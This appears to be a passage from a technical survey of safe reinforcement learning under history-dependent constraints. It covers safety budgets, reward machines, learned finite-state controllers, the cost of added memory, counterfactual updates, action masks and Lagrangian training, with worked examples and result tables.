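For a limit on a running total, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, store how much of the limit is left. Their *safety budget* $z$ starts at the limit $d$ and falls by the cost $l(s,a)$ of each step:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_l}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

In experiments with their own method, they set the safety discount factor $\gamma_l$ to 1, so $z$ is the limit minus the costs so far. With a limit of 10 units of a drug, a dose of 6 leaves a budget of 4. A second dose of 6 would take the budget to −2, while a dose of 2 would leave 2.

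Costs are never negative, so a budget that has fallen below 0 cannot recover. The agent incurs its normal task cost while $z \ge 0$ and a large fixed cost $n$ at every step once $z < 0$. If $n$ were infinite, any policy with a finite expected cost would stay within the limit with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best achievable cost for finite $n$ converges to that for infinite $n$ as $n$ grows, and that an optimal policy needs only $s$ and $z$. However, a very large $n$ can make training unstable. When they trained an agent to balance a double pendulum, setting $n$ to 10,000 or more produced more runs with extreme costs.

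In one task, a robot had to reach a goal near a hazard while keeping its cost within a limit of 20. The table gives its costs during training.

| Method | What the limit applies to | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | nothing | 16.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| Lagrange multiplier | average over runs | 19.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| Conditional value at risk | average over the worst runs | 0.9 | 0 | 33.0 |
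| Safety budget | every run | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with a Lagrange multiplier met its limit on average, but at least a tenth of its runs had a cost of 52 or more. The agent with a safety budget avoided this and earned slightly less reward (2.77 compared with 2.96). In practice, it did not satisfy the constraint with probability 1. At most about 1 per cent of its runs had any cost, so the overall average of 0.19 means that those runs had an average cost of around 19 or more, roughly the whole budget.

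These methods pursue different goals, so the table does not isolate the effect of memory. Another experiment isolates it better, because the researchers kept the cost $n$ for overspending but hid the budget from the agent. On the double pendulum, the agent became overcautious, leaving much of its budget unused and doing its task worse. On a single pendulum, hiding the budget made little difference. Every run started from nearly the same position, so the budget at each step was similar across runs and the agent lost little information. A designer who tests from only one starting position could therefore wrongly conclude that the memory is unnecessary.

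Because the limit is the starting value of $z$, one policy can also work with several limits. Agents trained with a limit of 60 and tested with limits of 40 and 80 performed about as well as agents trained for those values, although a few runs exceeded the limit. Agents trained with random limits between 5 and 100 were safer.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, argue that agents often need the budget even if the limit applies only to the average. In their example, two safe paths cross inside a hazard zone, and switching from one to the other at the crossing breaks the limit. Suppose the limit is 20, the first path costs 15 before the crossing and 5 after it, and the second costs 5 before and 15 after. Switching from the first to the second costs 30, while switching the other way costs 10. The cost passes the exchange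 test, since $20 + 20 = 30 + 10$, but the rule that every run must cost at most 20 fails it, because both original runs satisfy the rule and one of the switched runs does not.

The example is a good argument for memory when the limit applies to every run, but a weaker one when it applies to the average across runs. For any policy with memory, there is another with the same expected reward and expected cost that chooses actions randomly, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and time. Adding the budget to the state therefore can't raise the best achievable expected reward under an average limit.

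Adding the budget to the state can still make that policy easier to learn. The agent can then see at every step how close it is to a violation, instead of finding out only after the run. On a pendulum task, a standard Lagrangian method with the budget almost never exceeded its limit on average, while the same method without the budget had trouble converging. Both used default settings, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could improve the version without the budget.

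Simmer also varies the starting budget during training. It starts with a strict budget and relaxes it towards the real limit, for example from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. One version tightens the budget again if violations increase. Varying the budget reduced violations during training but required more experience, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies. It did not prevent a burst of violations at the beginning.

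### From a written rule to an automaton

Designers can build a flag or a budget by hand, but a rule with several clauses is harder to encode, which is why *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (2013) automates the work. The designer writes the rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and software translates it into an expanded state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) traces the technique to software verification, where engineers use automata to check whether a program can ever break a rule.

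With $\Box$ for "always" and $\neg$ for "not", the rule against touching lava after water is

$$\Box\,(\text{water} \rightarrow \Box\,\neg\,\text{lava}).$$

One way to translate the formula is to work out, after each event, what the rest of the run must satisfy. Before the agent touches water, the whole formula still applies. Afterwards, the agent must never touch lava. If it does, nothing later can repair the violation. These three cases are the automaton states in the table of hazards.

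*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) attaches rewards to such an automaton. A *reward machine* has a finite set of memory states and a separate reward function for each. After every step, a *labelling function* $L(s,a,s')$ lists the named events that just occurred, and these events determine the next memory state.

In their example, a robot must deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to "has coffee" when the robot reaches the coffee. Reaching the office with coffee earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, while reaching it without coffee earns nothing. Stepping on a decoration ends the task without a reward in either state. The reward for reaching the office is therefore non-Markovian if the state is only the robot's position, but Markovian if it also includes the machine's state. A safety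 penalty can use the same construction with negative rewards.

A reward machine can distinguish histories only if regular expressions can describe the difference. It can count up to 25 splashes, for example, but it can't count without limit. If all runs have a known maximum length, any counter is also bounded, so a large enough machine can represent it. But no reward machine can apply the 25 per cent puddle rule exactly to routes of every length, because the balance in the table of hazards can rise or fall indefinitely.

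*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) converts regular expressions into automata and assigns a cost to each automaton state. One rule forbids a game-playing agent from moving left, right, left, right, or the reverse. Another forbids four moves in a row in the same direction. When a rule depends only on the agent's own actions, a program can run the automaton one step ahead and block any action that would break the rule. The agent then never breaks it, as long as it always has a permitted action.

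Their results for simulated robots are weak evidence that memory helps. Adding the automaton's state to the robot's observations reduced violations in 9 of 12 tasks, while reward rose in 7 and fell in 5. But the rule in these tasks was to avoid touching hazards, and the automaton's state recorded only how close the nearest hazard was, which the robot's distance sensors already supplied. The improvement probably came from presenting current information more clearly rather than from remembering past events.

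An automaton's state can also show which events are currently dangerous. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) finds the automaton states from which the agent can no longer complete its task, then forbids the events that lead into them. For the water and lava rule, "no lava" becomes a safety condition only after the agent has touched water.

### Learning the memory from labelled runs

If nobody can write the rule down, a designer can learn the automaton from labelled runs, as Srivastava and colleagues do in *controller-assisted safe planning* (CASP). Their *finite-state controller* is an automaton whose transitions can be random. It reads a run from start to finish and predicts whether the run has no side effects, mild ones or severe ones.

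The designer supplies a labelling function, which reduces each step to a few yes-or-no features. For the car, these features are a puddle with pedestrians nearby, a puddle without them, high speed, and arrival at the destination. The designer also chooses the number of memory states, which they call nodes. The data contain the features and the final label of each run, but not the nodes that the controller passed through. *Expectation-maximisation* fits the controller in spite of this gap:

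1. Choose initial probabilities for the transitions between nodes and for the labels at the end.
2. For each run, use these probabilities to calculate how likely each path through the nodes is, given the features and the label. Add up the results to get the expected number of times the controller made each transition.
3. Replace each transition probability with its share of the expected transitions. If a fast splash led from node 2 to node 3 an expected six times and to node 4 twice, the new probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Update the label probabilities in the same way.
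4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

No round makes the observed labels less likely, but the procedure can converge to a solution that is only locally optimal, so the initial probabilities may matter.

They trained controllers of different sizes on 75 runs of a box-pushing task and 300 runs of the driving task, then tested them on 305 other box-pushing runs and 1,155 other driving runs. In the box-pushing task, the side effect is mild if the robot dirties 25 per cent of a rug or less, and severe if it dirties more.

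| Nodes | Accuracy, box-pushing | Accuracy, driving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 69.0% | 74.3% |
| 7 | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| 8 | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| 9 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

The jump at seven nodes suggests that smaller controllers could not store enough information about earlier steps. Adding more nodes would not make the driving controller exact, because no fixed number of nodes can reliably apply the 25 per cent rule to routes of every length.

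Such small datasets were enough partly because the designer had already chosen the features. The controller can learn how past splashes combine only after a person has identified splashes as relevant.

### Planning with the learned controller

The planner combines the environment with the controller. If $\delta(m' \mid m,\sigma)$ is the probability that the controller moves from node $m$ to node $m'$ when it reads features $\sigma$, then

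$$P(s',m' \mid s,m,a) = P(s' \mid s,a)\;\delta\big(m' \mid m, L(s,a,s')\big).$$

The unknowns in the planning problem are the *occupancy measures* $y(s,m,a)$. Each one is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ while the controller is at node $m$. The planner maximises $\sum r(s,a)\,y(s,m,a)$ subject to constraints that are all linear in $y$:

- For every pair $(s',m')$, the expected visits equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other pairs:
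$$\sum_a y(s',m',a) = b_0(s',m') + \gamma \sum_{s,m,a} P(s',m' \mid s,m,a)\,y(s,m,a).$$
- The expected discounted frequency of each type of side effect is at most a tolerance $\alpha$.
- The expected task reward falls short of its maximum by at most the slack.

The planner works with visits because the same problem is not linear in the policy's probabilities. Once it has found the best $y$, the probability of action $a$ is $y(s,m,a)$ divided by the sum of $y(s,m,a')$ over all actions $a'$.

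Discounting changes what the tolerance means because the label arrives only at the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a side effect in a 30-step run counts as only about 0.75 of one, so a tolerance of 0.1 would allow side effects in about 13 per cent of such runs. Srivastava and colleagues avoid this problem in their main experiments by setting the tolerance to 0.

CASP was compared with the lexicographic method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, which was given a perfect model of per-step side effects. The table shows what share of 10,000 simulated runs had a mild or severe side effect that depended on the whole run.

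| Task | Slack | Lexicographic method | CASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing | 15% | 97% | no policy found |
| Box-pushing | 20% | 98% | 0 |
| Box-pushing | 25% | 98% | 0 |
| Driving | 15%, 20% or 25% | 99% | 0 |

Most of this difference may be unrelated to memory. CASP can use the whole slack on one action, but the lexicographic method divides it across all decisions, so it would not let a robot with a slack of 5 protect the rug by wrapping its box, which uses all 5. The lexicographic method also failed in 97 to 100 per cent of runs when the side effects were Markovian and no memory was needed. A fairer test of memory would run CASP's linear program with a per-step penalty and no controller.

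A tolerance of 0 is also a weak test of memory. A car without memory can satisfy it by slowing down at every puddle, as long as the slack covers the delay. Memory is more useful when the user accepts some fast splashes, because the car then has to track how many it has left.

### Every one of these methods expands the state

Srivastava and colleagues object to adding memory to the state because planning the agent's main task over the larger state space may take too much computation. But their own method, CASP, also plans over an expanded state, since its linear program has a variable for every combination of state, node and action, and they assume that the agent can observe the current node.

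The objection is better understood as being about the memory's size and origin. An exact record of the past may have far more possible values than the seven or eight nodes of a small controller, and a designer who has not foreseen the side effect can't choose the right record in advance. A small learned controller avoids both problems, but it makes some wrong predictions. If it is kept separate from the original model of the task, engineers also don't have to revise and retest that model.

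A separate memory can also be reused in new surroundings. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), an underwater robot had to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the shipwreck first, and avoid coral reefs. The learning algorithm recovered the structure of the correct automaton from 1,000 sampled runs, with all probabilities within 0.02 of the true values. When the researchers moved the fish onto the route to the shipwreck, the planner used the same automaton to find a new route that visited the fish first. The test favoured the method because an automaton had generated the sampled runs.

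The memory added to the state can also be a recurrent summary. In Low and Kumar's safety model, the summary $h$ is a memory variable whose update rule is learned from data. Their agent chooses its actions from both $s$ and $h$, and a version given only $s$ could not fully comply with the safety rule. Early and colleagues also add their network's summary to the agent's state, and describe this as expanding the problem into an MDP.

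Low and Kumar present keeping the safety model separate from the task as an advantage, because new safety data need not change the underlying state space. But retraining the safety model can change what the numbers in $h$ represent. A policy that relies on the old numbers may respond wrongly to the new ones, so the designer would have to retrain the policy too. A hand-built counter of hot passes, by contrast, still counts the same thing when the designer changes the limit.

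For any learned memory, the proof guarantees additivity only for the penalty that the memory determines, which may differ from the true harm. Labelled runs can reveal the difference. Suppose two runs reach the same state with the same memory value, neither having broken the rule so far, and then continue identically. If people consistently label one safe and the other unsafe, the memory has lost information about the past that affects the harm. This check is practical for a controller with eight nodes, but it is harder to apply to recurrent summaries because two runs will rarely have exactly the same one.

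## What the added memory costs

An eight-node controller multiplies the number of states by at most eight, but other kinds of memory multiply it by millions. The objection that an expanded state makes planning intractable therefore holds only for some hazards. A designer can usually tell which ones by counting the values the memory can take.

### Counting memory values

Consider a planner that keeps its results in a table, for a task with 100 states and 4 actions. The crudest form of memory stores the most recent state-action pairs. There are 400 possible pairs, so the last three can form $400^3$ = 64 million histories, though many of these cannot occur. If every action has only one possible outcome, the state three steps ago and the three actions since then determine the rest of the history, which leaves $100 \times 4^3$ = 6,400 histories. If each action can lead to three different states,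 there are up to $100 \times 12^3$ = 172,800.

A memory built for one hazard is usually far smaller. To detect four hazardous steps in a row, the agent needs a counter with five values, from 0 to 4, which turns 100 states into 500. But the sizes of separate memories multiply, so six independent counters of this kind have $5^6$ = 15,625 joint values and turn the same 100 states into more than 1.5 million.

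The rule that a robot may spend at most 15 per cent of the last 20 steps outside a zone allows three steps outside. When the robot takes a new step, it needs a record of the previous 19, and a yes-or-no record of 19 steps has $2^{19}$ = 524,288 patterns. Most of them contain four or more steps outside, so the robot has already broken the rule, and a single value, "violated", can stand for them all. The number of patterns with three or fewer is

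$$1 + 19 + 171 + 969 = 1{,}160,$$

so 1,161 memory values are enough.

Even this is slightly too many. Suppose the robot's only step outside was 19 steps ago. That step counts towards only one more window, which can contain at most two steps outside, too few for a violation. The robot can therefore treat this record as if it were empty. Merging all records that are equivalent in this way leaves 1,140 values plus "violated".

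Averages take more memory to track. Low and Kumar's walking robot had to keep its average speed over 50 steps below a limit. As with the zone, a running total is not enough, so the robot has to store its previous 49 speeds. Even if it rounds each speed to one of ten levels, a table would need $10^{49}$ entries for every state.

An approximation can use much less memory, but the designer has to know its error. A fading average, for example, gives the newest speed a weight of 2 per cent and the old average a weight of 98 per cent. If the robot stands still for a long time and then runs at top speed for 50 steps, its true 50-step average is 100 per cent of top speed, but the fading average is only $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64 per cent. A safer option is to store totals for blocks of five steps and count the whole of the oldest block even when part of it has left the window. This estimate is never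 too low, and it is too high by at most four steps' worth of speed, or 8 per cent of top speed. It requires storing eleven totals and a counter for the position within the current block.

### The smallest memory for a rule

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, find the memory that a temporal-logic rule needs by working backwards, with a step called *regression*. For example, a rule might penalize touching lava if the agent touched water at any earlier time. For the penalty to apply now, the agent must have touched water by the previous step. Going back another step gives the same condition, so one bit of memory is enough. If the penalty instead applies only when the agent touched water exactly three steps ago, the condition one step back becomes "two steps ago", and then "one step ago". These are separate facts, so the memory needs a bit for each.

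The wording of a rule can therefore affect the size of the memory more than the length of time the rule covers does. If a pump must not run exactly 20 minutes after a valve opens, and the valve can open in any minute, the memory needs 20 bits, or about a million possible values. If the pump must not run at any time within 20 minutes of the valve opening, the memory only needs to hold the time since the latest opening, which has 21 possible values. A designer who is free to choose between two such rules could adopt the second, which is stricter but needs far less memory.

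*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* gives an exact test for whether an expansion is as small as possible. The agent must be able to reach every expanded state, and no two expanded states may share both an original state and the same rewards for every possible continuation. A designer can merge any two that do, as with the robot's old step outside the zone. The size of the smallest expansion depends on the kind of rule. If the reward comes the first time that $n$ conditions hold together, this size is a constant multiple of the original. If the conditions must hold one after another from the start, the multiple is proportional to $n$. If the reward depends on whether all of them held $n$ steps ago, the multiple is proportional to $2^n$.

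To find the smallest expansion, a method must first examine every state of the task. In the worst case, the time and space this takes grow exponentially with the length of the rule. A second method avoids this step by building the expansion while the planner explores. It can't look ahead, so it may record events that turn out not to matter. For example, if the water lies behind a one-way door and there is no lava beyond it, the smallest expansion doesn't record whether the agent has touched water, but the second method's expansion does. In the experiments, the second method often saved computing time overall, despite the extra states.

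The experiments also exposed a flaw in the method meant to find the smallest expansion. When several conditions each earned the same reward, it recorded which ones had held, although only the total reward mattered. Its expansion grew in proportion to the number of conditions, while the other method's stayed within three times the original size. Tracking only the total can also save memory in safety problems. If six counters each record up to four incidents of a different type, and the limit applies to the total number of incidents, the designer can replace the six counters, which have 15,625 joint values, with a single counter from 0 to 24.

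### What grows with the memory

Let $S$ be the number of task states, $A$ the number of actions and $M$ the number of memory values. *Value iteration* is a form of dynamic programming that recalculates the value of every state in repeated sweeps. Each state and action can have up to $S$ possible next states, so a sweep without memory takes up to $S^2A$ multiplications. With $SM$ expanded states, we might expect up to $(SM)^2A$. But a fixed update rule allows only one next memory value for each next state, so the work is at most

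$$S^2MA,$$

which is $M$ times as much as before, not $M^2$. This saving disappears if the memory updates at random, as in the controllers that Srivastava and colleagues learn, because each step can then lead to several memory values.

Their linear program has $SMA$ variables and $SM$ constraints that balance arrivals and departures.

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities also has to gather experience. It must try an action about 400 times in one state to estimate the probability of an outcome to within five percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. If the agent learns about each combination of state and memory separately, it needs about $400\,SMA$ tries in total. The next table applies these formulas to the task with 100 states and 4 actions.

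| Memory | Values $M$ | Variables in the linear program | Multiplications per sweep, at most | Tries, if learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 400 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| one five-valued counter | 5 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| zone record, violations merged | 1,161 | 464,400 | 46 million | 186 million |
| six five-valued counters | 15,625 | 6.25 million | 625 million | 2.5 billion |
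| zone record, unmerged | 524,288 | 210 million | 21 billion | 84 billion |

A modern computer can handle the first three rows easily, but the fourth takes longer. The number of tries, in the last column, is the most serious problem for a real robot. A robot taking ten actions a second would need about seven months of continuous operation for 186 million tries. This number is also the easiest to reduce, because the memory doesn't affect what happens next in the task, so a try at one memory value is equally informative about the transition probabilities at all the others. An agent that estimates these probabilities once and then plans with the known update rule needs only the 160,000 tries in the first row, although planning still takes longer as $M$ grows.

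### Reusing one experience for every memory value

Agents that learn values directly, without estimating transition probabilities, can reuse experience too. *Q-learning*, for example, keeps an estimate $Q(s,m,a)$ of the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ with memory $m$. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, it moves this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',m',a').$$

Toro Icarte and colleagues add *counterfactual updates*. After each real step, the algorithm goes through every possible memory value $\bar m$. For each one, it calculates the reward and next memory value the agent would have received if its memory had been $\bar m$, then updates $Q(s,\bar m,a)$. They prove that Q-learning with these updates still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

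The main safety benefit of the counterfactual update is that an agent can learn about harm without causing it. Suppose the delivery robot went through the cool aisle first, so its flag is 0, and takes the hot aisle at step 2. It earns 3 and does no damage. The counterfactual update reuses this pass as if the flag were 1, with a reward of $3 - 10 = -7$. The robot therefore learns to avoid a second hot pass after making only one. Without the update, it would have to make two hot passes in the same run to learn this.

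The designer must know the penalty for every memory value, and the past must affect only the penalty. If the first hot pass also weakened the robot's motor, a second pass would go differently, and the counterfactual update would be wrong. The designer would then have to add the motor's condition to the task state.

Counterfactual updates can greatly improve learning. In one experiment, a simulated two-legged runner earned a reward each time it completed a lap between two points, and a memory recorded which point came next. With counterfactual updates, the runner averaged nine laps per run by the end of training. Without them, the same learning algorithm did no better than a random policy after 30 million steps. A runner heading for one point often reaches the other by accident, and counterfactual updates let the algorithm learn from these accidents.

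Counterfactual updates help less when the extra experience contains no new rewards. In a second task, the runner had to pass five points in order and earned its reward only at the last. Some runs with counterfactual updates succeeded, but the results were unreliable. The same should be true of penalties, because changing the agent's imagined memory won't teach it what lava does if it has never touched lava.

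Counterfactual updates also take computing time, since one real step produces an update for every memory value. The next table gives average running times with the memory in the state, with and without these updates.

| Task | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Office grid, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Office grid, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds |
| Crafting game, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
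| Crafting game, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes |
| Touching moving balls, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Touching moving balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours |
| Two-legged runner, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours |

The times rise most with several tasks because each step then updates the memory values of every task. The last three rows used neural networks on a graphics processor, which can process many updates in parallel, so a single task took little or no extra time. If a robot's steps are slow or dangerous, it is usually worth doing more computation to take fewer real steps.

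*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) extends the method to machines with counters, and *About Time* (2025) extends it to machines with clocks. A clock that runs from 0 to 1,000 would require 1,001 updates per step for each state of the machine, and three such clocks would require about a billion. *About Time* therefore updates only clock values close to the real one, usually less than five away. With a distance of four, one clock needs at most 9 updates and three clocks at most $9^3$ = 729, not counting the different waiting times the method also tries. But the agent then learns about distant clock values only when it gets near them. If a hazard begins after 900 seconds, experience from the first minute would not directly teach the agent anything about it.

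### Rules about the past

A neural network can avoid the table by taking the memory as extra inputs, so six counters add six numbers rather than 15,625 copies of the task. The network still has to learn how the counters affect the best action, but it can generalise from the combinations in its training data. For a network, the number of stored values therefore matters more than the number of combinations.

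*Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to compare two ways of writing safety rules. The first is a *shield*, a program that blocks unsafe actions. It is built from a rule about the future, such as "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". Software translates the rule into an automaton, then works out which actions could force a violation later. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the rule. Ignoring constants, a rule of length 5 could need $2^{2^5}$ states, or about 4.3 billion.

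Their alternative is a *mask*, which gives each action a condition on the past, such as "the valve may close only if it has been open for three seconds". Whether the condition holds depends only on present events and on which of its parts held one step earlier, so the agent can store one bit for each part and update the bits after every step, however long the run. The number of bits grows in proportion to the length of the rule, so the number of bit combinations is at most singly exponential in that length. A rule of length 5 has at most $2^5 = 32$ combinations.

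In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks to four guests. It may serve each guest at most one drink and one snack, and may not serve alcohol to children. The mask depends on whether each guest has had a drink and whether each has had a snack, which takes eight bits to record. A table must allow for all 256 combinations of these bits, while a network needs eight more inputs.

The masked robot never broke the rule, because the mask removed the forbidden actions. It also earned more reward and learned faster than a robot that was given extra reward for obeying the rule and still broke it a median of 164.5 times. Varricchione and colleagues attribute the faster learning to having fewer actions to choose from, so the result is evidence for blocking actions rather than for any particular kind of memory.

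One proof shows that a mask does not prevent the agent from learning the best policy that obeys it, and a second shows that masks can express any restriction a shield can if both have the same information. However, the second proof does not limit the length of the equivalent mask. A rule that is short when it refers to the future could become very long when rewritten as a condition on the past, and the saving from using a mask would disappear.

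A mask also leaves more work to the designer. In another example, a hot water tank must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The mask allows the valve to open only at 93 litres or less, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and bring the tank to 99. It allows the valve to close only at 4 litres or more, because three seconds of outflow could leave 1 litre. A shield would calculate these margins from a model of the tank, but the designer of a mask has to work them out, and a mistake could leave the agent with no permitted action.

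### Where the cost remains

Counterfactual updates and masks both assume that the designer knows which events matter. If the hazard is unknown, a cautious designer might record many events in case one proves relevant. Flags for 20 events have about a million combinations, and if the record also tracks the order in which the events first occurred, there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders for all 20. A network could take such a record as input, but it would need enough labelled runs to learn which parts matter.

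Learning a small memory from data avoids storing all this, but the memory's transition probabilities have to be learned. A controller with $M$ nodes that reads $k$ yes-or-no features has up to $2^k M^2$ of them. With eight nodes and four features, the maximum is 1,024, although some combinations of features never occur. Srivastava and colleagues found that training took longer as they added nodes, so they planned with only seven or eight. Four nodes were enough for side effects that depended on a single step.

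Learned memory also makes it harder to reuse experience. An algorithm can go through all eight nodes of a controller, but not every value of a recurrent summary, which is a list of real numbers. Retraining the memory makes the memory values in the agent's stored experiences outdated, so the designer has to replay each run from the start to calculate new ones. This is possible only if the designer kept whole runs, not just separate steps.

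Even a hand-built memory depends on the accuracy of the detector that feeds it. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that detectors recognise every event correctly, but acknowledge that this is unrealistic for many real problems. Suppose a detector misses one splash in 20. After ten splashes, the probability that the counter is right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent. The agent could keep a probability for each possible count, but it would then have to plan with a list of probabilities instead of a single number.

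Interacting hazards require a lot of computation even when the designer understands each one perfectly. Planning for each hazard separately would require less, but the plans may conflict. One counter might show that the robot should leave the hot aisle while another shows that it has used the cool aisle too often. The best action depends on all the counters together, so a table needs an entry for every combination, and full counterfactual updates for six five-valued counters take 15,625 calculations after every step. Updating only counts within one of the real values would reduce this to at most $3^6$ = 729. This maximum still triples with each new counter, so the designer should first check whether any of the hazards share a limit and can share a counter.

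## Training a policy and checking the result

Linear programs and tables of values work when a task has a limited number of states. For a robot with continuous positions and speeds, designers usually train a neural network as the policy. The network takes in the state, and the memory if there is one, and outputs a probability for each action. Training changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in many small steps.

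### The training loop

Let $\hat C(\tau)$ be a safety model's estimate of the probability that run $\tau$ is unsafe, and let $d$ be the share of unsafe runs that the designer accepts. In their 2023 paper on safe planning, Low and colleagues train the policy by solving

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\theta}\;\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat C(\tau)\big] - d\Big),$$

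where $J_R$ is the expected reward and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. If there are several kinds of side effect, each has its own limit and multiplier. The training loop has four steps:

1. Collect a batch of runs with the current policy.
2. Score each run with the safety model and average the scores to estimate the share of unsafe runs.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if this share is above $d$ and lower it if the share is below $d$, but never let it fall below 0. With a step size of 2, a limit of 5 per cent and a batch that is 30 per cent unsafe, $\lambda$ rises by $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$.
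4. Change $\theta$ slightly in the direction that most increases reward minus $\lambda$ times the share of unsafe runs. Then return to the first step.

The delivery robot shows why this loop can be unstable. Suppose the robot can't remember its first pass, and the designer accepts damage in 5 per cent of runs. If it takes the hot aisle at step 2 with probability $q$, it earns $1+2q$ on average and causes damage in a share $q/2$ of its runs. The objective is then

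$$1 + 2q - \lambda\,(q/2 - 0.05),$$

which rises with $q$ when $\lambda$ is below 4 and falls when $\lambda$ is above 4. The best policy within the limit has $q = 0.1$, but no value of $\lambda$ makes it the only best choice. Below 4 the robot does best by always choosing hot, and above 4 by always choosing cool. The multiplier therefore moves up and down around 4, and the policy swings with it. Small steps dampen the swings, but the policy may still be over the limit when training stops.

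An agent can exceed the cost limit even when it trains on the exact costs. In the experiments for TraCeS, Low and colleagues also trained agents on the true costs with a standard Lagrangian method. The average cost of these agents exceeded the limit of 25 in 5 of the 12 tasks, which fits the method's known tendency to oscillate around the limit. The training loop aims only to make the final policy safe. Many runs early in training may be unsafe, so the designer needs a simulator or a separate filter that blocks dangerous actions.

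### One number for a whole run

Step 4 of the loop needs a gradient, which measures how the share of unsafe runs would change if each parameter changed slightly. With a per-step penalty, an action can't affect the penalties that came before it, so training can judge each action by only the penalties that follow. A run-level penalty is a single number for perhaps hundreds of actions, so the credit assignment problem returns. For runs that a safety monitor has halted, *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) addresses this problem by estimating a cost for every step before training a policy.

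Low and colleagues first derive a gradient that uses the single number directly. Let $P(\tau;\theta)$ be the probability of run $\tau$ under the policy. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\hat C(\tau)] = \sum_\tau \hat C(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta P(\tau;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat C(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(\tau;\theta)\big].$$

The probability of a run is a product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Only the last of these depend on $\theta$, so the logarithm leaves a sum over actions:

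$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\hat C(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat C(\tau)-d\big)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Subtracting $d$ doesn't change the estimate's average, because the probabilities of all runs always add up to 1, but it makes the estimate less noisy. This *score-function estimate* doesn't require a model of the environment or the derivative of the safety model.

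The factor $\hat C(\tau)-d$ is the same for every step in a run. If $d = 0.05$ and the safety model gives a run a 0.95 probability of being unsafe, training makes every action in that run less likely, with a weight of 0.9. If the probability is 0.01, training makes every action in the run slightly more likely, with a weight of 0.04.

The estimate is still correct on average. A harmless action occurs in both safe and unsafe runs, so the pushes in each direction cancel, but only over many runs. Suppose a run has 100 steps, with two equally likely actions at each. Each step has its own parameter (the log-odds of the first action), and only the action at step 1 determines whether harm occurs. With $d=0.05$, the average push on the parameter that matters is 0.25 per run. The random pushes on the other 99 parameters together have a typical size of about 3.3, or 13 times as much. The designer would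 have to average a new set of about 180 runs for every update to reduce this noise to 0.25.

Errors in the safety model add further noise. Low and colleagues also warn of over-correction, since training discourages the harmless parts of an unsafe run along with the harmful part.

### Differentiating through the run

The second method, the *pathwise estimate*, calculates how a small change in each action would alter the safety model's output. It requires a known model of the environment. The designer writes each random action and each random state as a smooth function plus noise whose distribution does not depend on $\theta$:

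$$a_t = m_\theta(s_t) + k_\theta(s_t)\,\epsilon_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = \mu(s_t,a_t) + \sigma(s_t,a_t)\,\xi_{t+1}.$$

Here $m_\theta$ and $\mu$ are the averages, $k_\theta$ and $\sigma$ set the amount of randomness, and $\epsilon_t$ and $\xi_{t+1}$ are the random draws. Once the computer has fixed the draws, $\theta$ determines the entire run, and the gradient can move inside the average:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\hat C(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,\xi}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \hat C(\tau)\big], \qquad \nabla_\theta\, \hat C(\tau) = \sum_t \left(\frac{\partial \hat C}{\partial s_t}\frac{d s_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial \hat C}{\partial a_t}\frac{d a_t}{d\theta}\right).$$

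The second equation is the chain rule. The terms $ds_t/d\theta$ include the effect of earlier actions on later states, which the computer calculates step by step from the model of the environment.

Unlike the score-function estimate, this one can weight the steps of a run differently. Suppose the safety model gives a run a 0.60 probability of being unsafe. Driving 0.1 metres per second faster at step 40 would raise this to 0.65, while doing so at step 10 would not change it. The gradient then penalises speed at step 40 but not at step 10. When the agent chooses from a list of actions instead of a continuous range, Low and colleagues use a smooth approximation called the Gumbel softmax.

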